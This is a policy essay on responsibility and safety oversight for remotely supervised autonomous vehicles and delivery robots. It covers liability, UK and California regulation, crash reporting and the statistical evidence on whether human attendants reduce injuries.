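Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News coverage in the following weeks blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them hid the roles of the control room's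 designers and of managers who had cut corners on testing valves.

Vasquez fits this pattern only partly. An attentive operator would have had a few seconds to respond, so she had some real control. She deserved part of the blame, but she was the only person prosecuted for a failure that Uber's managers had made more likely.

The idea applies more clearly to people with less control. A Tesla monitor in the passenger seat may be unable to steer while a remote operator drives the car towards a fence. A fleet monitor checking 20 robots sees each one only about once a minute. A company could still write "responsible for safe operation" into either job description, but the worker would have little ability to ensure it.

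Responsibility is harder to assign when a remote assistant is involved. The assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin made a clear mistake, but Waymo had designed the system so that one "No" was enough to send the car past extended stop arms. Disciplining the assistant would not fix that weakness.

### The case for a named person

Supporters of personal responsibility argue that people take more care when they have something to lose. Representative Buddy Carter objected in a letter to the Secretary of Transportation that remote workers abroad could make life-threatening decisions and "not face the consequences" (Carter, 2026). A driver who could lose a licence has a reason to put the phone away and to refuse a shift when exhausted. If responsibility is spread across a company, each employee may assume that someone else is dealing with a problem.

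A named person may also be easier to reach. State senator Dave Cortese, who wrote California's SB 1246, said emergency crews need a direct line to someone who can act, "not a corporate voicemail". His office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes an autonomous vehicle stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

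The threat of punishment probably deters deliberate choices such as watching television, though it did not deter Vasquez. It can do much less to stop people who are trying to pay attention from gradually losing it. Compensation does not depend on finding a culprit. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter more than two years before anyone was charged. Near Redwood City, the officer needed someone who could move the vehicle, and that person's licence would have mattered little.

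Personal responsibility makes the most sense for remote drivers, because they steer and brake. Even so, holding them responsible is fair only if they can refuse to drive when the video is poor or the street is too narrow. The company chooses the equipment, the shift length and the number of robots per operator, so it should be responsible for those choices.

### Licensed operators in Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government create licences for companies that oversee journeys where no one in the vehicle is responsible for it. A licensed operator should have "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" on those journeys. It must also be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

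The word "detection" could require a company whose staff only wait for requests to show that it has some other way of finding errors the software makes with high confidence, because those errors do not trigger requests. The Act also covers the whole journey, including any part when nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. If a remote driver takes over from the software for a few minutes, the licensed company is still responsible for overseeing the trip.

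The company may pay a contractor to provide remote staff, but *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* states that the licence holder would keep ultimate legal responsibility. When the government judges a company's repute, it may consider whether the company has misled regulators anywhere in the world. The document also proposes that remote assistance "should not be safety critical" and that the software should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The school bus in Austin shows how hard it is to maintain that distinction, because an assistant's yes-or-no answer can determine whether a vehicle passes children getting on a bus.

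When an authorised system is driving, the person who would otherwise be the driver is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. If the system asks that person to take over, they become responsible only after a transition period. The international standard for automated lane-keeping systems sets that period at a minimum of 10 seconds. In Tempe, the first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because she was supervising experimental software that no authority had approved to drive unwatched.

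The licensing scheme still needs detailed regulations. In June 2026 the UK government was consulting on the draft safety principles it will use to authorise vehicles, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026). The scheme also seems a poor fit for sidewalk robots, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* refers to authorising "road vehicles" and the government's examples of delivery vehicles are light and heavy goods vehicles. Coco's London robots may therefore remain outside the scheme.

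### Notices of noncompliance in California

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when they see its driverless vehicle break a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration papers or gives it to a company representative. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the vehicle had put someone at risk, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

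A notice has no fixed penalty. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV largely relies on companies to submit the notices they receive. The DMV could restrict or revoke the permit of a company that fails to do so, but only if it finds out about the failure.

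The DMV can impose stronger measures when it sees a pattern. Before the new rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it took formal action against just two companies. It can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle. The DMV can therefore require a human on board as a sanction for a company with a poor record, instead of requiring one for every company. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its vehicles an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

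An officer can issue a notice to the company only if the driving software was engaged. If a remote driver runs a red light, the officer would presumably have to cite that person instead, and may have no way of telling who was driving. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules, counts the vehicle as autonomous when the software is driving. The company would therefore still receive a notice if its car broke a traffic law by following a remote assistant's wrong answer.

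California also regulates how companies respond to officials at the scene. Remote staff must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles out of an area officials have closed, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). During the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive. From July 2028, SB 1246 will also let parking enforcement officers request a technician. Violating that law will not be a crime, but cities and counties can sue and keep the penalties, according to CalMatters.

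These rules cover motor vehicles on public roads. In practice, cities issue permits for sidewalk robots, so an officer who sees a robot cross against a red light apparently cannot issue a notice of noncompliance.

### What pedestrian status does to fault

After the collision in Songdo, the robot's operator argued that the robot had the status of a pedestrian, so the car's driver was at fault. The driver replied that the robot had crossed on a red light. No court decided who was right. The two sides settled privately, and the driver deleted the post that had made the dispute public, according to Asia Business Daily.

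Pedestrian status lets a certified robot use sidewalks and crosswalks, and requires drivers to look out for it there. But pedestrians must obey signals too, so the driver is not responsible for every collision. South Korea's Road Traffic Act also requires a robot's operators to control it accurately and not endanger others. In Songdo, a remote controller had taken the robot across, so the controller's conduct should matter at least as much as the robot's legal category.

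The comparison with a pedestrian is even weaker when the robot injures someone. A person walking into a wheelchair user at 5 km/h does far less damage than a 100 kg machine at 15 km/h. Courts would have good reason to expect more care from a company that puts such a machine on a sidewalk.

### Records of who was in control

In Songdo, the robot's records could have shown what the controller saw and when the controller told it to cross. Investigators of a remote-control collision need at least four kinds of record:

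| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Mode | Whether the software or a person was driving, and when control changed |
| Commands | What the person ordered, and when the order reached the machine |
| Video | What was on the operator's screen, including any freeze |
| Delay | How much of a slow response came from the network and equipment |

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a remotely driven van that has the delays measured in the Luxembourg prototype. The picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the screen, the driver responds in 1.14 seconds, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to take effect. The van's log shows 1.64 seconds between the pedestrian appearing and the van responding. Without records of the delays, the driver seems half a second slower than they were, and at 40 km/h the van travels 5.6 m in that time. The clocks in the van and the control centre must agree, because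 an error of 0.3 seconds would hide most of that half-second.

Remote assistance requires further records, including the software's question, the pictures sent with it, the assistant's answer and what the software did next. For fleet monitoring, investigators would want to know how many robots the person was covering and which one was on the screen. California's DMV can request data after a notice, including video and the vehicle's speed, braking and steering commands. The California State Assembly's summary does not mention messages between the vehicle and an assistant.

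Regulators also need the original records. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 m). According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

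### Crash reports and sidewalk robots

The main US source of public crash data is an NHTSA order that requires certain companies to report crashes, including those that kill someone or send them to hospital. The report form has a field for the type of operator, but companies do not always fill it in usefully. According to Electrek, Tesla's report on the May 2026 Houston crash was the first of its 22 to list a remote operator. The others left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle, even though remote operators had been driving in two of those crashes. Because Tesla also withheld its crash descriptions until May 2026, the public could not learn from the federal data for about ten months that a remote operator had driven a car into a fence in Austin.

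NHTSA has since shortened the form and no longer requires several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. This saves duplicate work, but a second report could have exposed a mistake in the first. Consumer Reports said in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the revised order did not do enough about underreporting.

NHTSA's Standing General Order on incident reporting applies only to companies the agency has named and served with it. The order defines an operator as a company running an automated motor vehicle on a publicly accessible road, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). Federal law defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways, which appears to exclude a robot built for sidewalks.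 If a robotaxi hit a delivery robot, the robotaxi company might be the only one of the two required to report the crash.

The public therefore learns about many sidewalk collisions only if someone films them. Millions of people watched video of Mark Chaney's mobility scooter hitting a Serve robot, but a similar collision on an empty street might leave no public record. Cities could fill this gap by making crash reports a condition of their permits.

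California's new rules for road vehicles are a partial model. When a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane, the company must report the incident, how long the vehicle stayed there and whether it blocked an emergency crew, but only if someone had to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A van that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an assistant answers, and then drives on by itself, would not appear in these reports.

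### Operators abroad

Carter also objected in the letter that Waymo's workers in the Philippines are not subject to US jurisdiction. This matters less for compensation than for prosecution. A US court can order a company that operates in the US to pay compensation, wherever its staff work. To prosecute a worker in the Philippines, US authorities would probably have to request extradition, which few prosecutors would attempt over a minor collision.

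Licensing is also harder to enforce across borders. California requires remote staff to have a driving licence, but the DMV has told the legislature that a foreign one is valid. Remote drivers must also have no negligent-driving points on their record, which is hard to check if foreign authorities do not share convictions with the DMV. California can bar someone from working on vehicles in the state but cannot revoke a Philippine licence.

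SB 1246 will end this problem for remote drivers but not for assistants. An earlier version would have required both groups to hold a California licence, a requirement Reason Foundation called "an arbitrary geography-based restriction". Cortese's office said it wanted remote staff to know California's traffic laws (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *No Driver, No Oversight*). An exam on those laws could achieve this wherever they work.

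Getting evidence may be the biggest practical problem. A US court can generally order a company to produce records it controls, but it usually needs another government's help to compel a worker abroad to testify. The records might show that an assistant answered "No" but not whether the picture was too dark or the question was confusing. A permit could require the company to keep its records where the regulator can obtain them and to make remote staff, including contractors' staff, available for interviews. Cities would need to put the same conditions in their permits for sidewalk robot companies with control centres abroad, because California's rules for remote staff do not cover those companies.

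## Does requiring a human on the spot make deliveries safer?

No published study of sidewalk delivery robots or road delivery vehicles appears to have tested this directly. Weinberg and colleagues noted that even simple observational studies of robots among pedestrians are scarce. A fair test would run the same delivery robots on the same streets over the same months, with an on-site attendant on only some trips, and compare injuries per trip or per kilometre. It would assign attendants to trips at random, so that the company could not send them only to the hardest streets.

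The test would also have to count injuries to the attendant. Based on Starship's averages, someone walking with a robot would cross about 20 roads per delivery, and an attendant on board can be hurt in any collision. The test should also record harm other than injury. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites an incident in which a delivery robot blocked a curb ramp and kept a wheelchair user from getting out of the street.

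The nearest evidence comes mostly from robotaxis and test cars.

### San Francisco with and without safety operators

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in a single city, excluding freeways. It combined California's mileage and crash reports with federal crash reports.

| Vehicles in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
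|---|---|---|---|
| Uber cars with human drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with safety operators, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo cars, 2022–2023 | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, unpaid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, paid rides, 2022–2023 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Neither the Cruise comparison nor the Waymo comparison isolates the effect of the safety operator, although a defender of a human-on-board rule could cite the first and an opponent could cite the second. The row for test cars mixes four companies with software of different quality, so it does not show how often Cruise's own cars crashed with someone at the wheel. The driverless cars also ran later, and more often at night, when the streets were emptier.

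Waymo's 14 crashes are too few to give a precise rate. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles, and the rate for supervised cars is well within that range. The injury figures are even weaker evidence. Supervised cars had 23 crashes with reported injuries, or 2.5 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in about a million miles, but a fleet with the same injury rate as the supervised cars would also have had none over that distance about 8% of the time.

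### Why attended machines can look more dangerous

Companies put people on board when they do not yet trust the software, so deliveries with a person on board may have more accidents even if that person makes them safer. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. When doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often even if it works.

Suppose an immature robot would injure 40 people per million trips without an attendant, and an attendant prevents half of those injuries. A mature robot injures two per million without an attendant. If the company sends attendants only with the immature robots, it will record 20 injuries per million attended trips and two per million unattended ones. Attendants halve the risk from the immature robots, but from these rates they would seem to make robots ten times as dangerous.

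Differences in maturity can be far larger than that. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. It had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Waymo's software is also Level 4, so a study that grouped vehicles by level would treat very different systems as alike.

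Comparing raw crash rates can be misleading, because companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report damage of any amount, while ordinary drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found one crash per 42,017 miles among test vehicles with safety operators between 2014 and 2017, against about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars, a 12-fold difference. The higher rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the test cars caused more crashes, since in the most frequent type of collision another car ran into the back of the test car.

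The bias can instead favor attendants if a company starts with them on quiet streets in good weather, then removes them as it expands into busier areas. Attended deliveries would then look safer because the conditions were easier.

South Korea stopped requiring one attendant per robot, but no incident counts that would allow a before-and-after comparison seem to be public. In his August interview with Jeon (전), Baemin's Kim Byoung-oh said that a blind spot directly behind the company's earlier robots had caused no major problem, but he gave no figures. Even good counts would be hard to interpret, because the robots, their routes and fleet sizes changed along with the rule.

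### Crashes that safety operators prevented

One way to avoid confounding is to simulate what the car would have done each time a safety operator stepped in, had the operator not intervened. The software, street and traffic are then the same in both cases. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used this method for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators.

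The researchers restarted the software in simulation from the moment the operator took over. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved. The simulations produced 29 contacts that had not happened on the road. The cars had 17 actual contacts with an operator on board, so on these figures the operators prevented 29 of 46 contacts, or 63%, including five of the eight events in the paper serious enough to set off an airbag.

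This is the best available evidence that a person in the driver's seat can reduce crashes, but the 63% figure is uncertain. Waymo built the models and ran the analysis itself, and each simulated road user responded in only one way, although real people vary. The calculation also assumes that the 17 actual contacts would have happened without an operator. None of the 46 contacts was likely to cause severe injuries, so the study cannot show how many severe injuries an operator prevents.

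An older estimate for Waymo's test cars is lower. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, plus seven that Waymo's simulations predicted would have happened if nobody had been able to take over. Operators therefore prevented a third of the total. The automated car would have caused all seven simulated crashes, while other drivers were at fault in all 14 real ones. This makes sense because a safety operator can correct the car's mistakes but can do little about a driver approaching from behind.

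Both estimates come from periods when operators had plenty of practice at taking over. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers in 2019, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Most were unrelated to safety, but they kept the operators involved. An attendant who has not touched the controls for a month may do worse.

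Insurance claims also allow a comparison of one company's cars with and without a human at the wheel. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against private drivers in the same postcodes (Insurance Journal, 2023). Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 35.2 million miles with a specialist at the wheel, and none over 3.9 million miles without one.

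The driverless cars' record of zero injury claims in 3.9 million miles doesn't show that removing the specialist made them safer. If human drivers have about one injury claim per million miles, a 92% reduction leaves 0.08 per million. At that rate, the driverless cars would have had only about 0.3 claims over that distance, so zero was the most likely result whether or not specialists made a difference. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, 2023) therefore describes the larger set of supervised miles as more statistically robust.

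### Tesla's monitored robotaxis

All 17 of the robotaxi crashes in Tesla's federal reports that happened between July 2025 and March 2026 occurred with a safety monitor on board, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In seven, another road user hit a Tesla that was stationary or creeping forward. In two, a remote operator was driving. In five others, the software drove into a stationary object, such as a chain, a trailer hitch or a pole, at between 1 and 18 mph, and the monitor did not prevent it.

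The reports cover only crashes that happened, so they can't be used to count the crashes that monitors prevented. Having a monitor in the car also exposes someone to injury who would not be in an empty delivery van. Two of the 17 crashes caused injuries. In one, the monitor reported pain after an SUV ran into the back of the car. In the other, the remote operator drove the car into a fence. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was probably the monitor.

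Tesla's robotaxi crash rate is disputed. An earlier Electrek article put it at three times that of human drivers, while the later one concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so any rate depends on a separate mileage figure. Tesla has been removing its human monitors since January 2026. Mileage figures for cars with and without monitors would allow a useful comparison of crash rates, although the remaining monitors may be in the newest and hardest areas.

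Tesla's larger safety claims concern customers' cars, in which a driver supervises the software. Its executives have called these cars ten times as safe as human-driven ones. If the data supported this claim, they would be evidence for combining software with a person on board. In a letter published in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national count of tow-away crashes, which includes many milder ones, and its fairly new cars with the whole, much older US fleet.

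The senators also criticised Tesla for attributing a crash to the software only if it was active within five seconds of the impact. Swiss Re and Waymo also used five seconds, while federal reporting uses 30. With a five-second cutoff, a company could record a human error when the software created a dangerous situation and the driver took control eight seconds before the collision. Someone deciding whether to require attendants can avoid choosing a cutoff by counting every crash on attended trips, whoever was in control, because the requirement would put the attendant and the software on the street together.

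### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's record shows that a vehicle can have a low crash rate with no one on board to supervise it. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. There were also significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

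Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the federal crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold in new places or for other companies.

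Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58. The company chose the method, but it publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the analysis.

These studies compare driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision, so a safety operator might still reduce the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 64 involving driverless cars and 25 involving supervised ones. They could not calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars because Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. They want companies to report monthly mileage separately for supervised and driverless operation, which would be an easy way to get a better answer.

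The types of crash that still occur suggest a limit to how much an operator on board could improve safety. Almost half of the injury crashes in Waymo's latest figures are rear-end collisions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that in federal data on the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. An operator can do little to prevent a car from hitting the vehicle from behind, and could be injured in the crash.

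Jang also shows how empty vehicles affect injury statistics. About 52% of the driverless vehicles that crashed had nobody inside, compared with 3% of supervised ones. Among 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty vehicle and 44% of those with an occupied one, though trips with passengers may differ in other ways, such as speed and route. Empty seats bias a study of driving skill, but they benefit a delivery company because fewer people are at risk of injury. An on-board attendant would partly offset that benefit.

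Even selecting the driverless crashes is difficult, because companies fill in the operator field differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator for cars with nobody on board. Jang found that a search for "None" between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A researcher who relied on that field would mistake Waymo's results for the whole industry's and leave out Cruise, which had the worse record in San Francisco.

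### What sidewalk data can show

Sidewalk robots have no comparable injury statistics. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) reports no pedestrian safety incidents in about 3,000 trips during the US pilot that included Pittsburgh. Weinberg and colleagues recorded a Pittsburgh robot colliding with a seated café customer, which apparently did not count as a pedestrian incident. Streetsblog USA reports that drivers hit the pilot's robots several times. The safety record therefore depends on what the organisers chose to count. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center has raised the idea of standard incident protocols.

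Companies' own statements are hard to use for the same reason. After one of its robots crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, Coco said its robots had covered more than a million miles and that this was "the first incident of this kind", according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Because that statement covers only one unusual type of crash, it doesn't show how often the robots hit people.

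Close calls are much more common than injuries, so they are easier to study. On the Arizona campus, Gehrke and colleagues found that the more serious conflicts clustered near narrow and intersecting paths without markings showing where to walk. If an attendant helps anywhere, it is probably at places like these. But the researchers did not compare attended robots with unattended ones, and nobody has established how many close calls correspond to one injury.

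### How many deliveries a test would need

Serious injuries from sidewalk robots are probably so rare that it would be hard to tell, even from a large fleet's record, whether attendants prevent them. If the true rate were three serious injuries per million deliveries, a company would still have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing a million deliveries without one. A million deliveries without a serious injury therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three per million. By the same reasoning, 3,000 deliveries without one rule out only rates above about one in a thousand.

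Comparing two groups takes far more data. The number of deliveries needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the injury rates per delivery without and with attendants. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one that does not exist. If the rate is one per million without attendants and half that with them, each group needs about 47 million deliveries. The researchers would expect 47 injuries in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

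Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* reports just over 10 million deliveries in the company's entire history. The two groups together would need 94 million, about nine times as many. Starship's total rose from 7.1 million at its 2024 count to 9.6 million a year later. At that pace, the test would take about 38 years, and the robots would change many times before it finished.

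More frequent outcomes and larger effects make the test easier:

| Rate without attendants | Deliveries per group if attendants prevent half | Deliveries per group if they prevent 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 47 million | 15 million |
| 10 per million | 4.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 100 per million | 470,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 per 100 | 4,700 | 1,500 |

A city could run a useful trial within weeks by counting close calls that happen about once per 100 deliveries. It could randomly assign attendants to some trips and ask reviewers to score the robots' video for close calls. However, the reviewers might see the attendant, which could bias their scores, and pedestrians may give a robot more room when someone is walking beside it. Fewer close calls on attended trips would be good evidence that attendants make the sidewalk easier to share, but weaker evidence that they prevent serious injuries.

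The samples are also too small to settle the political argument. A company cannot prove that attendants are unnecessary from a few hundred thousand deliveries without incident, and a union has no injury data showing that attendants make deliveries safer. The outcome therefore depends on which side a city requires to prove its case. Attendants will stay for years if the burden is on the company, but may never be required if it is on the critics.

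### Attendants during testing and in new areas

The case for an attendant is strongest when the software is new, because new software makes more mistakes for the attendant to catch, and frequent interventions help the attendant stay alert. Each intervention also shows engineers an example of what the software gets wrong. Waymo adds simulated versions of these examples to a library it uses to test later software.

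A temporary requirement needs a rule for when it ends. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages for road vehicles, from testing with a safety driver to full driverless service, and progress depends on performance. For sidewalk robots, a city could require 30,000 attended deliveries in a row in which nobody had to step in to prevent a contact. That would show, at 95% confidence, that intervention was needed less than once per 10,000 deliveries. A fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day could complete 30,000 in a month.

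It is hard to tell which interventions were necessary. A cautious attendant will stop the robot for hazards it would have handled, and a company eager to finish testing may discourage attendants from stepping in. Simulating what would have happened without each intervention, as Schwall and colleagues did, would help identify unnecessary stops. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of video for mistakes that the attendant missed or did not report.

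A good record in one place does not fully carry over to another, as the gap between Waymo's results in Phoenix and San Francisco suggests. It makes sense to bring attendants back temporarily when a company enters a new city, introduces a heavier or faster robot, or operates in snow for the first time. Software updates are harder to handle this way because they are frequent and can introduce errors across a whole fleet, as happened with Waymo's school bus fault. Sending attendants with a small share of the robots for the first few days after a major update would cost much less than sending them with every robot all year.

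No test finds every fault, which is a reason to keep attendants permanently. Attendants also help in ways that crash statistics don't measure. But once the software is mature, an attendant might work for several years before there is an error to catch. For a road delivery vehicle, an independent emergency brake is probably a better permanent safeguard against collisions than an attendant.

### What permanent presence costs

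If an attendant earns $20 an hour and each delivery takes half an hour, the attendant adds $10 to the cost of a delivery. That is more than the $3 to $4 that Starship says its robots save. Sharing one attendant between several robots would lower the cost, but only if the robots travelled together.

The cost of preventing one injury is the attendant's cost per delivery divided by the number of injuries prevented per delivery. For example, if an attendant costs $10 per delivery and prevents half of the injuries from an immature robot that would injure 100 people per million deliveries, each prevented injury costs $200,000. Once the robot improves to one injury per million, each prevented injury costs $20 million. These figures are illustrative, but the cost rises a hundredfold because the injury rate falls a hundredfold, and it would rise further if the attendant became less alert.

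A permanent requirement could also do harm if companies responded by withdrawing their robots and people delivered the orders by car instead. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told reporters after a collision in Chicago that every robot trip "is one less trip a car has to make", according to GRASP Lab. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, a million deliveries with three-mile round trips would involve about 0.6 such crashes.

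Whether replacing robots with cars would cause more harm depends on how often the robots injure people, which is unknown. If unattended robots seriously injure one person per million deliveries, the car trips would be somewhat safer. If the rate is 0.1 per million, the car trips would be about six times as harmful as the robot deliveries they replaced.

Kashani's claim is also too simple, because some orders would otherwise go by bicycle or on foot. Kim told Jeon that Baemin's robots take orders that riders tend to avoid, and some of these might otherwise not have been delivered. Robots also need field teams, who may drive to reach them. A city could estimate the real effect by asking customers how they would have got their order without the robot and counting the vehicle trips that support the fleet.

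The choice is starker for road delivery vehicles, because a van that must carry a qualified driver saves little by driving itself. A permanent rule requiring a driver would probably keep people driving most vans. That would lead to more injuries if driverless vans performed as well as Waymo's cars, but it would prevent crashes if they performed like Cruise's cars in San Francisco, which crashed about four times as often per mile as Uber's human drivers. No delivery company has published enough driverless mileage to show which of the two its vans would more closely match, so a regulator has better grounds for judging each company's vehicles separately than for setting one permanent rule for all.
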